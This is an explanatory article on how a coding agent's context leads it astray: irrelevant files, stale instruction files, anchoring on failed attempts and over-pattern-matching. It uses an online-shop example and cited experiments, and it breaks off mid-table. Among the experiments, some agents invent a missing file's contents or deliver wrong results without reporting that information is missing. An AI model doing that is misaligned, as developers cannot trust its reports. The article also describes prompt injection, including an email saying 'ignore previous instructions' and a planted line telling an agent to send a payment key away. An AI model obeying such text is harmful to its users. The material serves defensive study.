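# How Context Misleads Coding Agents: Distraction, Resistance to Change and Over-Pattern-Matching

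## What a coding agent reads, and three ways its context can mislead it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and reads the results before it takes the next step. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, assembles its input and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. The model's context is all the text it receives at a given step.

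Much of that text is irrelevant to the user's request, and it can make the agent's work worse (distraction). The agent may also keep an earlier attempt, requirement or rule after the request or the facts call for something else (resistance to change). Or it may act on a resemblance to something familiar when the details of the case call for a different answer (over-pattern-matching).

### One session, from prompt to final reply

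Suppose an online shop, written in Python, stores prices as floating-point numbers, so that a book costs 19.99. Floats hold most decimal fractions only approximately (in Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004). To remove the rounding errors, a developer asks a coding agent to store all money as integer cents. She adds that yen amounts, which have no cents, should stay in whole yen. The steps that follow are the usual ones for a coding agent.

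According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex CLI starts its first prompt with a system message, the tool definitions and the base instructions. It then adds, in order, a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developer and the user, the working directory, and finally the user's request. The user's standing instructions usually come from a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a team records its build commands, conventions and project layout.

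The model now produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the shop, the agent might run the tests, open `cart.py` and `invoice.py`, edit both and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a request to fix failing tests takes four turns: a test run with three failures, a look at two files, an edit with a second test run, and a closing message. Larger jobs involve dozens of tool calls.

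Almost nothing leaves the context while the agent works. In Codex CLI, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that this is deliberate because it lets the server reuse earlier computation. When the agent makes its last edit in the shop, the context still holds the output of the first test run, including every warning, the old float versions of both files, and whatever the agent tried first.

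The exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a summary as the text nears the limit of what the model can process in one call. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost when this happens. Anthropic also says that Claude Code re-reads the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder from disk after a compaction. The remark about yen may therefore disappear while an old line in the instruction file survives word for word.

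### Instructions, tool output and memory

| Text | How it reaches the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | As an instruction from the harness's maker | Every call |
| Instruction file | As a user message, after the system prompt | Start of the session |
| The request | As a user message | When the user sends it |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | As the model's own output | Accumulates |
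| Source files | As tool output | When the agent opens them |
| Test results and warnings | As tool output | After each command |

Developers train models to rank these kinds of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that opens a message telling it to ignore previous instructions and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that treats all text alike will comply. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above third-party content such as tool output. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, meaning one that conflicts with the higher ones or is unrelated to them, and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. The team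 treated every instruction inside tool output as misaligned.

Training strengthens a model's tendency to follow the ranking, but the harness does not enforce it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) put a developer level between system and user, and used further training to raise GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model still failed in some cases, even after training aimed at this skill.

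Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, blame this ordering for coding agents' habit of following outdated instruction files over the code. They document that Claude Code places the file's instructions in a user message, with a preamble that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". The source code is better evidence of how the project works today, but it arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest. The hierarchy sorts commands by who issued them, which doesn't help an agent decide which of two descriptions is true.

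How a text reaches the model can matter more than which file it came from. Anthropic notes that if a CLAUDE.md only tells the agent in prose to read AGENTS.md, the model sees AGENTS.md only if it opens the file. The same rules then arrive as tool output. Putting rules in CLAUDE.md itself doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory rules.

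Parametric memory, which is what a model knows from training, also influences a coding agent, but the table omits it because it is not in the context. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the coding skill of language models to the open-source code in their training data, from which they learn syntax and common programming patterns. It adds that this knowledge stops at a cutoff date. Parametric memory has no place in the hierarchy and leaves no entry in a session log, and a developer cannot remove a memorised routine the way she can remove a misleading file from the context.

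### A test for incidental context

Incidental context is material that should not change what counts as a correct result for the request. Researchers can test whether it does harm by holding the request and the correct result fixed, varying one item of that context, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

In symbols, let *r* be the request, *e* the material the task needs, *x* one further item and *x′* a neutral replacement for it. Write *S* for the set of acceptable results. The item is incidental if the swap leaves that set as it was:

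*S*(*r*, *e*, *x*) = *S*(*r*, *e*, *x′*)

It misleads the agent if the agent's result *y* is then less likely to be acceptable with the item than with its replacement:

P(*y* ∈ *S* | *r*, *e*, *x*) < P(*y* ∈ *S* | *r*, *e*, *x′*)

A person has to judge the first condition, which is about the task. The second is about the agent, and testing it takes more than one pair of runs because the same agent can produce different code from the same input.

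This kind of comparison predates coding agents. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 grade-school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

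OpenAI's model code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%), and a common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, so the extra sentence explains the drop much better than a lack of skill does.

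The paper's most dramatic result deserves more caution. With the same prompting, the model got only 6 of the 100 problems right under every variant of the added sentence. Part of that result is ordinary unreliability, since each problem had about 40 variants in the sample, and a model that erred at random on just 2% of them would get every variant right for fewer than half of the problems. The models are also long out of date, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and still found that irrelevant context disturbed both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

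### Three ways to get the cents wrong

In the shop example, the first test run prints a deprecation warning about a date library that only the sales report uses. The agent rewrites the date handling in four files, then returns to the prices but leaves half of `invoice.py` unconverted. A developer can test for distraction by suppressing the warning and running the same request again. If the agent then reliably finishes the conversion, the warning was the cause. A run that converts every price correctly is still worse if it also rewrites four files the developer didn't ask it to change.

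In resistance to change, the agent adjusts the printed totals but leaves `cart.py` storing 19.99, then reports that the conversion is complete. Experimenters can't test the old code's influence by simply removing it, because the agent has to read the code in order to change it. The session history is easier to vary. For example, a developer might first ask for a discount function, which the agent writes with floats, and then ask for prices in cents. For comparison, the experimenter gives only the request for cents in a fresh session with the same files, including the discount function, and adds neutral text to match the length of the original session. If the agent converts the prices in the fresh session but leaves the floats in the original one, the earlier exchange caused the resistance.

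"Resistance to change" describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a will. One form is anchoring, in which the agent produces something close to what is already in the context because it is there.

In the third case the agent does convert the prices, using a routine common in web shops that multiplies by 100, rounds, and stores the result as an integer. This is correct for dollars but turns 500 yen into 50,000, even though the request explicitly covered yen. This is over-pattern-matching, and an experimenter can test for it by varying how closely the task resembles the familiar one. The project may, for example, have an empty function named `to_cents`, whose name prompts the agent to write the usual body. Renaming it consistently to `convert_amount` doesn't change what the program does, so any difference in the agent's work comes from the name. If the agent multiplies the yen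 by 100 under either name, the function's name isn't the cause, and the agent may have recalled the routine from parametric memory merely because cents were mentioned. The experimenter then has to disguise the task itself by changing the wording of the request while keeping its logic, for instance by using two invented currencies of which only one has a subunit.

Practitioners have sorted such failures differently. Drew Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, distinguishes four kinds. In context poisoning, an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it. In context distraction, the context grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects what it learned in training. In context confusion, the model uses superfluous material, and in context clash, parts of the context conflict. Breunig's "confusion" therefore covers what is usually called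 distraction, where irrelevant material makes the model's work worse. His own example of distraction is an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that played Pokémon and tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. That is closer to resistance to change, and Google's team called the observation anecdotal.

None of his four terms covers the yen case, because they classify what is in the context, while the problem with the familiar routine is that the agent relies too much on its training. In *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) apply the four terms to coding agents and recommend, for example, a fresh session for each task. However, they write from experience at one company and point out that there are no established metrics for whether such a workflow helps.

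### Failures with other causes

A wrong result in the shop can also come from a missing fact rather than misleading context. For example, the payment provider might accept only decimal strings, while no file in the project mentions this. The agent then sends integers, and payments fail. The fix is to add the missing fact, since there is nothing to remove. Compaction can cause the same problem. If the summary dropped the remark about yen, the resulting 50,000 looks like over-pattern-matching, but the agent no longer had the detail it seems to have overlooked.

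The test does not work for an ambiguous request. "Clean up how we handle money" could mean integer cents, Python's exact decimal type or just tidier function names, so there is no single correct result to hold fixed. Lack of skill is easier to recognise in principle, because an agent that lacks the skill fails about as often when the context contains only what the task needs. In practice, it is hard to tell apart from being misled by context. Guo and colleagues report the same difficulty with the instruction hierarchy, where a model that seems to have ranked two instructions wrongly may just be bad at following instructions.

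Prompt injection is the hardest to separate, because it passes the counterfactual test. Suppose someone plants a line in a package's documentation that orders the agent to send the shop's payment key to an outside address. Deleting the line removes the behaviour, just as with the deprecation warning. But an attacker wrote this line to take over the agent, and that matters for the defence. Wallace and colleagues trained models to answer as if they had never seen the injected text. This works as a training target because the user's task never depends on the injection. The same approach would fail for `cart.py`, because the agent needs the file to convert the prices in it.

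### When copying is right

Existing code is usually good evidence of what a project needs. Suppose the developer had asked only for a refund function, without mentioning cents. Every price in the shop is a float, so the agent should use floats too. A function that returned 1999 to callers expecting 19.99 would refund a hundred times too much. Under the counterfactual test, the surrounding code is not incidental to this request, because the correct refund function would be different if the shop already stored cents. The agent can tell only from the request whether to follow the float code in `cart.py` or replace it.

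Some evidence from a much simpler setting suggests that models benefit from loosely related text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football" for the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". When a sentence about Russia and Russian came first, the model shifted to "Spanish" and "Spain". The added sentence did not contain the answer, but it showed what kind of answer was wanted, much as a neighbouring module does for a new function. Sentence completion by a small model is weak evidence about coding agents, but it is some reason not to treat every unrequested line as noise.

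Mixed requests are harder still. If the developer wants cents in a new refunds table but wants the rest of the shop's code unchanged, the agent has to use cents inside the table, keep the existing floats outside it, and convert values that pass between the two. If she doesn't say whether the old prices should change too, the surrounding code can't settle the question, and the agent should ask her.

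## Distraction by irrelevant files, search results and guidance

In the online shop, a deprecation warning about a date library distracted the agent from the prices. The right fix depends on the cause. The context may have grown too long for the model to use well, whatever the extra text was about, in which case the developer should start a fresh session sooner. The content may matter more than the length, since the agent is more likely to act on a warning than on neutral padding, and then she should silence the warning. Or the agent may have failed because it worked on the dates and never opened the file that explains how invoices round tax. In that case she should add the missing fact, although this makes the context longer still.

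These explanations are hard to separate, because irrelevant text also adds length, and an agent reading it may read less of what it needs. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) argues that most of a coding agent's reading is wasted and that it is more useful to ask what the agent needs when it edits.

### Counting the facts an edit lacks

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, turn that question into a count. For an edit *e*, let *C* be the facts that must be right for the result to pass its tests, *R* the facts in the agent's recent context, and *K* the facts the model knows from training. Then

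*D*(*e*) = |*C* ∖ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

*D* is the number of facts the edit needs that the agent can get from neither its context nor its memory. Mohammadi et al. call this coherence debt, because the parts of a program have to stay consistent with one another.

Suppose the shop's agent is about to edit `invoice.py`, and the edit depends on four facts:

- `cart.py` now returns whole cents.
- The tests expect half a cent of tax to round up.
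- Python's built-in `round` sends halves to the nearest even number.
- The payment provider accepts only decimal strings.

The agent has read `cart.py` and the tests, so *R* covers the cents and the expected rounding. The model's training covers how `round` behaves. Only the provider's format is missing, so *D* = 4 − 3 = 1. If the agent reads ten files about the sales report, *R* grows but *D* stays at 1, whereas one line about the provider's format would bring *D* to 0.

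The formula contains no penalty for irrelevant text. Under it, such text can do harm only indirectly, for example by filling the context until compaction drops a needed fact, or because the agent stops reading before it reaches one. Evidence that clutter causes failures even when every needed fact is in view would therefore show that the theory is incomplete. Mohammadi and colleagues do allow for other causes of failure when *D* is zero. They also point out that *C* depends on the solution the agent chooses, since two correct patches can rest on different facts. Nobody has the full list of needed facts in a real project.

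### What happened when researchers withheld facts

Mohammadi's team therefore built tasks for which they had the list. They began with four invented programming libraries, each with 12 requirements for moving code from version 1 to version 2. Models given only a description of the job met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials. With the change log and the source files in the prompt, they met at least 9 of the 12 in 299 of 300 trials, and all 12 in 213. The team treats this as calibration, since nobody can guess the rules of an invented library.

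The next experiment varied how much information was missing. Each task had eight independent groups of three Python files, with four tests for each group. The files in a group all depended on one secret integer, which the project stated in only one place. The team hid the integer for some of the groups and ran each version six times.

| Groups without their integer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
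| Tests passed (average) | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Prediction, at four tests per integer | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The straight line is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the groups don't depend on one another and an agent can't work out a random integer from its surroundings. In an ordinary codebase, one missing fact can break a dozen features, or the agent can infer it from a neighbouring file. The experiment does show that the agents still completed the groups for which they had the integer. In a further version, the team either deleted the file with the integer or replaced it with a stub of the same length, and the median run again lost exactly four tests per integer. Since the loss also occurred with the stub, a change in the amount of text can't explain it.

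Reading more text didn't make up for the missing integers either. With four of the eight missing, Claude Code with four different models and Codex CLI all passed between 50% and 53% of the tests, although the number of tokens they took in varied widely. With nothing missing, Claude Haiku took in 5.7 million tokens over a run to get a perfect score, while Claude Opus took in 459,000 to get the same score. Most of these tokens are repeats, because the harness resends the conversation at every step.

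The agents also differed in whether they reported missing information. When the team deleted all eight integers, Opus reported in all eight runs that it could not proceed. Haiku did so in one of eight runs, and in three others it created the missing file with invented contents. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported the problem and delivered a wrong result each time. A developer who finds an invented value after a cluttered session may well blame distraction, even if the right value was nowhere in the project.

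### Length and distance

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the effect of distance by putting the integer in the prompt, then irrelevant filler, then the instruction that needed the integer. An agent running Claude Sonnet solved 24 of 24 tasks at every distance from zero to 128,000 characters, and solved none of 24 when the integer was left out. Two open models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, answered a single prompt without tools and also had perfect scores at distances up to 200,000 characters.

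The team acknowledges that a test can't reveal a small effect when every score is perfect. They tried a harder variant in which the model also had to do arithmetic with the integer. Qwen's success rate fell to between 8% and 19%, but it did not decline steadily with distance, and the best result came at 32,000 characters.

The flat curve is weaker evidence than it seems. At roughly four characters per token, 128,000 characters is about 32,000 tokens, which is modest for a coding agent. The filler was also unrelated to the task, and Shi and colleagues found that off-topic text does less harm than irrelevant text on the same topic.

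A further experiment by Mohammadi's team used real work as the extra text. They stated sixteen coding rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated programming jobs, one after another. In seven runs the agent obeyed every rule throughout and never reread them, although its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. This is better evidence against an effect of length alone, but it covers only rules simple enough to check from the syntax of the code, such as how to name a function, and finding a bug takes more than remembering rules like these.

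On bug fixing, the evidence seems to point the other way. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects. Each 64,000-token prompt was filled with code, including every file the correct fix changes, and the model had to write the whole patch in one reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of the tasks. GPT-5-nano solved none, but solved 31% as an agent with shell access.

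The 31% and 0% results came from setups that differ in much more than prompt length. An agent can open files one at a time, run the tests and correct a bad edit. A model limited to one reply has to produce a patch in exactly the right format without trying it, and many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist. A test of length alone would give the same model a short prompt with the same essential files and still allow it only one reply. Both models were also small, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

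Raju and colleagues also found that failed agent runs were longer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,538 tokens in successful runs and 15,554 in failed ones, and Qwen3-32B showed a similar gap. Long contexts might have caused those failures, but agents also try more things before giving up on a hard bug, so these averages don't establish the cause.

*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2025 that separate the causes. Du and colleagues added inert padding and found that performance fell steadily as the text grew. Levy and colleagues gave models questions whose answers draw on several documents. They raised the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant text fixed, which lowered performance by up to about 20%, though not for a Qwen model. In both experiments, models did worse even though, by the formula, nothing they needed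 was missing, so *D* can't be the whole explanation.

### Clutter in files the agent has to read

The location of irrelevant material may also matter, because an agent can skip a document but can't safely edit a file without reading it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by having agents move two web applications to a new version of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. They counted a run as successful only if all 79 tests passed.

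| Repository | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| With extra documents the agent could skip | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| With irrelevant code inside files it had to edit | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The pattern fits the idea that clutter hurts an agent's work when the agent can't avoid it. Claude may have failed because it missed something it needed. Reading too much doesn't explain the failures, because its median run read less from the cluttered files (24,200 bytes) than from the lean repository (35,497).

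Claude's nine runs across the lean and cluttered repositories are too few to be strong evidence that the clutter mattered. If it made no difference and the three successes fell at random among those runs, at least two would still fall in the three lean runs 23% of the time.

Other results from the same team weaken the pattern further. In the cluttered runs in the table, the agents could split the work among subagents. When a single agent did the whole job on the cluttered files, Claude succeeded in 1 of 3 runs and Codex in 3 of 3, so for Codex the harm may have come from splitting the work. In a separate batch, all six lean runs and all six cluttered runs failed, each passing between 97.5% and 98.7% of the tests. The lean repository is therefore an unreliable baseline, with two successes in three runs and then none in six. The team calls these results exploratory and says they show a direction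 at most.

Success on the cluttered repository rose to 2 of 3 runs for each agent when the prompt listed ten files to change, the required changes and the likely pitfalls. This is a further hint that the agents lacked facts, though it also rests on three runs per agent.

The theory is still unconfirmed on real repositories. The team scored runs on SWE-bench Verified by how many of the files linked to an edited file by imports had been read by the agent shortly before the edit. Across 122 runs, this score distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The models may already know these popular projects from training and so not need to read the files. Imports are also a crude guide to what an edit depends on, and captured only 40% of the true dependencies in the team's synthetic tasks.

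### Search results that cover more files

Some coding tools search the repository first and give the model a fixed number of snippets. Their developers often tune the search for recall, the share of the needed material that it finds. Adkins and Trapaidze tested whether better recall leads to more fixes. They gave models twelve snippets for each SWE-bench Verified task, and the models had no tools and could reply only once. The only change between runs was whether the search tool could return more than one snippet per file. When limited to one, it showed the model parts of about twelve files. Without the limit, the model saw about five files, often with several snippets from each.

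The broad selection contained the file that needed fixing in 87.8% of cases, compared with 80.6% for the narrow one. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 39.2% of the 500 issues with the broad selection and 46.8% with the narrow one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.0003). The difference was smaller for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which fixed 9.2% with the broad selection and 12.8% with the narrow one.

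The narrow selections were 5 to 6% longer, so length can't explain this. Missing code explains much of it, because a broad selection often contained the right file but not the lines that the fix had to change. In the shop, a snippet with the import statements of `invoice.py` would count as finding the file, although the agent needs the function that adds up the total. Having fewer unrelated files may also have helped. The setting changed both the code that was included and the number of unrelated files, and Adkins and Trapaidze don't claim to have separated the two effects.

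The exceptions support the missing-fact explanation. With BM25, an older search method that ranks text by the words it shares with the query, the broad selection did better by 3.2 percentage points, and taking several snippets per file brought in far fewer of the lines that needed changing. When agents could open any file, the experiment detected no difference between the settings, presumably because an agent with the right file can read the rest of it. The problem therefore mainly affects systems that can't look anything up.

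Small open models seem to do badly at single-reply bug fixing even when the prompt is short. Raju and colleagues reported 7% for 64,000-token prompts, and another open Qwen model of similar size solved only 9 to 13% from twelve snippets. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks.

In contrast, He, Sun and colleagues (2026), whose work Adkins and Trapaidze discuss, found that recovering more of the context a task depends on raised the number of solved issues on SWE-bench Verified from 352 to 393 out of 500. Only about 10% of what the compared systems retrieved was relevant, but they had room for tens of thousands of tokens or more, so they did not have to drop one useful snippet to fit another.

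*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents retrieve in their own searches. For 1,136 tasks in eight programming languages, experienced developers marked the code needed for the fix. The researchers recorded which code each agent opened and asked it to list the essential code before its final patch. They ran four models on a subset of 500 tasks with the same simple harness.

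| Model | Needed lines found (recall) | Share of lines that were needed (precision) | Tasks solved | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 53.0% | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% | 0.179 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 40.2% | 0.435 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 36.4% | 0.431 |

The usage drop in the last column measures how much of the context an agent retrieved went unused. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often see the right code and then fail to use it. *D* wouldn't capture this problem, since the code was in the agent's context. However, the usage drop seems to depend on what the agent declares. A model that reads a lot of code but lists little of it would show a large drop even if the unlisted code shaped its patch.

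The paper also concludes that all the models favour recall over precision. Its line-level figures show this for GPT-5 and Claude, but Gemini and Devstral have higher precision than recall. The two models that read the most irrelevant lines solved the most tasks. Among five harnesses running GPT-5, Prometheus had the lowest precision and the highest success rate (51.2%). These results suggest that missing needed code did more harm in these tests than reading unneeded code, though they don't show that irrelevant code is useful.

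Much of the apparent conflict comes from equating the right file with the needed fact, or a single reply with an agent's whole session. The evidence still conflicts on whether models reliably use facts that are fully in their context. The flat distance curve suggests that they do, while the padding and document-count experiments suggest that they don't. This may be because looking up one integer is much easier than combining evidence from several documents. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a decisive test, which would stop an agent just before an edit, copy its state, and then omit the needed fact, place it early or late, or repeat it at that point. Irrelevant text of equal length would serve as a control.

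### Instruction files and skills

People add instruction files such as AGENTS.md on purpose, and several harnesses have a command that makes the agent write one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help. The researchers ran four combinations of harness and model on 300 issues from popular Python projects, with and without an agent-generated file. They also collected 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed an instruction file, and tested the developers' version there as well.

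Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects (p = 0.87) and by 2% on the lesser-known ones (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Each condition on the new tasks had 552 runs, too few to rule out a real effect of a few percentage points in either direction.

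The effect on the number of steps and the cost was much clearer. Generated files added 2.45 steps per task on the popular projects and 3.92 on the others, and raised the cost of running the model by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files also made agents take more steps.

Length is an unlikely cause, since the developers' files averaged 641 words, a tiny part of what an agent reads in a session. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, and that they explore, test and reason more as a result. An instruction that is sensible in general can still distract an agent from a particular request. If the shop's AGENTS.md has an instruction to run all the tests and produce a new sales report after every change, the agent will do both even when the developer only wants a spelling mistake corrected on the invoice.

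It is harder to say whether the extra steps are a waste. Gloaguen's team counted a task as solved if all its tests passed. That measure doesn't count whether a file gets the agent to follow a project's naming rules, even if the project's developers care about them a great deal.

Model providers' most common recommendation for such files is to include an overview of the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues found these overviews unhelpful. This fits the missing-fact formula, because an agent can learn a project's layout by listing its folders, so an overview adds little. By contrast, a note about the payment provider's format gives the agent information it can't find in the shop's code. Gloaguen's team advises against generated files for now and would limit handwritten ones to requirements that the README doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions. An outdated rule is a more serious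 fault than a redundant one, because agents tend to follow the rule even when the code contradicts it.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads only when their description seems to fit the task. This avoids extra steps on unrelated tasks, but the agent can load the wrong skill. Suppose the developer's company has a skill called "currency handling", written for a shop that sells only in dollars. The request for integer cents matches the description, so the agent loads the skill and follows its advice to multiply every price by 100, including prices in yen. The results on AGENTS.md don't show how often agents load the wrong skill, since the harness supplied those files in every run. Repeated runs with and without a particular skill would show how it affects the results and the number of steps.

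## Anchoring on earlier attempts and existing bugs

Instruction files and skills come from outside the session, but an agent also adds its own work to its context. Suppose the shop's agent converts prices to cents with `int(price * 100)`. For a book priced at 19.99, Python computes 1998.9999999999998, and `int` cuts that to 1998. A test fails, and the harness appends "expected 1999, got 1998" to a prompt that already contains the faulty function.

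The failed attempt is useful because it rules out one program, and its test output shows that the answer is one cent too low. But it is also a complete, plausible-looking solution, so the agent may anchor on it and write something similar. For example, the agent might add 1 to the result, which passes this test but turns 20.00 into 2001.

### How models copy from their context

Researchers have traced one copying mechanism in detail. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its attention heads let it draw on earlier tokens. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions Michael Jordan, they make "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two steps. One head marks each token with the token before it, so "Jordan" is marked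 with "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token marked with "Michael" and makes "Jordan" more likely to come next.

The causal evidence comes from very small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that disabling induction heads in a model built only from attention layers shows that they support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, where Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified the heads by their copying behaviour because analysing the weights directly was much harder.

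*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens verbatim from heads that copy meaning, which are important for translation. A model might therefore repeat the idea of a failed program under new variable names, but this is an inference, as is applying the finding to coding agents. The mechanism explains how a model can copy a program, but not why it would do so after being told that the program is wrong. The retry experiments below infer anchoring from what the models wrote, without examining their internal workings.

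### Four ways to retry

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested whether a failed program helps or hinders the next attempt. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were the 378 short Python problems of a benchmark called MBPP+. Each model attempted every task once and then had up to eight retries at those it failed. The retry prompt repeated the task and added one of the following:

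- nothing, which is called blind resampling;
- the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong (the placebo);
- the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the observed value;
- the same test feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting (reflection).

The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | First attempt only | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Feedback with reflection |
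|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best with blind resampling, which showed them nothing of their failed attempt. Adding the attempt with the bare notice lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B, no method differed significantly from blind resampling. Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every size. The 1.5B model wrote 63,000 tokens with it and 345,000 with reflection.

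Verma then compared the text of consecutive attempts. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, versus 2 to 14% under blind resampling. Repeating a failed program wastes a retry. If each new program has probability *q* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent programs is right is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For *q* = 0.1 and eight retries, that is 57%. If five of the eight repeat the failed program, only three are new and the chance falls to 27%. A nearly identical retry can still succeed, though. In the shop example, replacing `int` with `round` changes one word and fixes the bug.

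### Why the control decides the conclusion

Test feedback helped the 1.5B model less than blind resampling did. Feedback raised its solve rate by 12.2 points over its first attempt alone, while resampling raised it by 18.3 points, a difference of 6.1 points. A developer who compared feedback only with the first attempt would miss this difference and conclude that the feedback worked.

Write *N* for the success rate without retries, *R* for blind resampling, *P* for the placebo and *F* for test feedback. Then

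*F* − *N* = (*R* − *N*) + (*P* − *R*) + (*F* − *P*)

The terms on the right are the gain from having more tries, the effect of seeing the failed program, and the effect of the test output. In percentage points, Verma's results are:

| Model | Feedback against no retry | More tries | Failed program | Test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +12.2 | +18.3 | −6.1 | 0.0 |
| 3B | +13.7 | +18.0 | −6.9 | +2.6 |
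| 7B | +10.1 | +11.1 | −1.8 | +0.8 |

None of the effects in the last column was significant. The placebo is needed to separate the effects of feedback from the effect of the failed program, because real feedback normally arrives with the code it criticises. In everyday use, too, if an agent fixes a function after a developer pastes in three error messages, that doesn't show the messages helped.

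Blind resampling requires good tests, which is not apparent from the table. In all four conditions, the retries stopped once a program passed the tests Verma used for scoring. Without good tests, a developer who resamples eight times still has to choose among eight programs. In a large project, starting again also discards whatever the agent has learned about the code.

### Is the failed program to blame?

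Verma also tested whether a longer prompt does the same harm whatever it contains. The test put two of the model's own correct solutions to other tasks before the request, chosen either at random or by their similarity to the request. Neither choice had a significant effect, and the results limit any effect to about 3.5 points in either direction. Verma concludes that the harm comes from the model's own failed attempt.

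The comparison is loose because the examples were tested on a single attempt per task, while the 6.1-point loss built up over eight retries. The examples were also correct and came from other tasks, so a wrong program for the same task might do just as much harm even if someone else had written it. The reflection results raise another doubt, because reflection made the 1.5B model's retries noticeably less similar to the previous attempt, but the model solved exactly as many tasks as with plain feedback.

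A second experiment with a placebo supports part of Verma's account. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 hard cases. Each case paired one model with a task it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. Every condition allowed four new attempts.

| Added to the prompt | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| A notice of failure, without the program | 23 |
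| Facts from the failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| The failed program and the notice | 8 |
| The failed program and generic advice | 11 |
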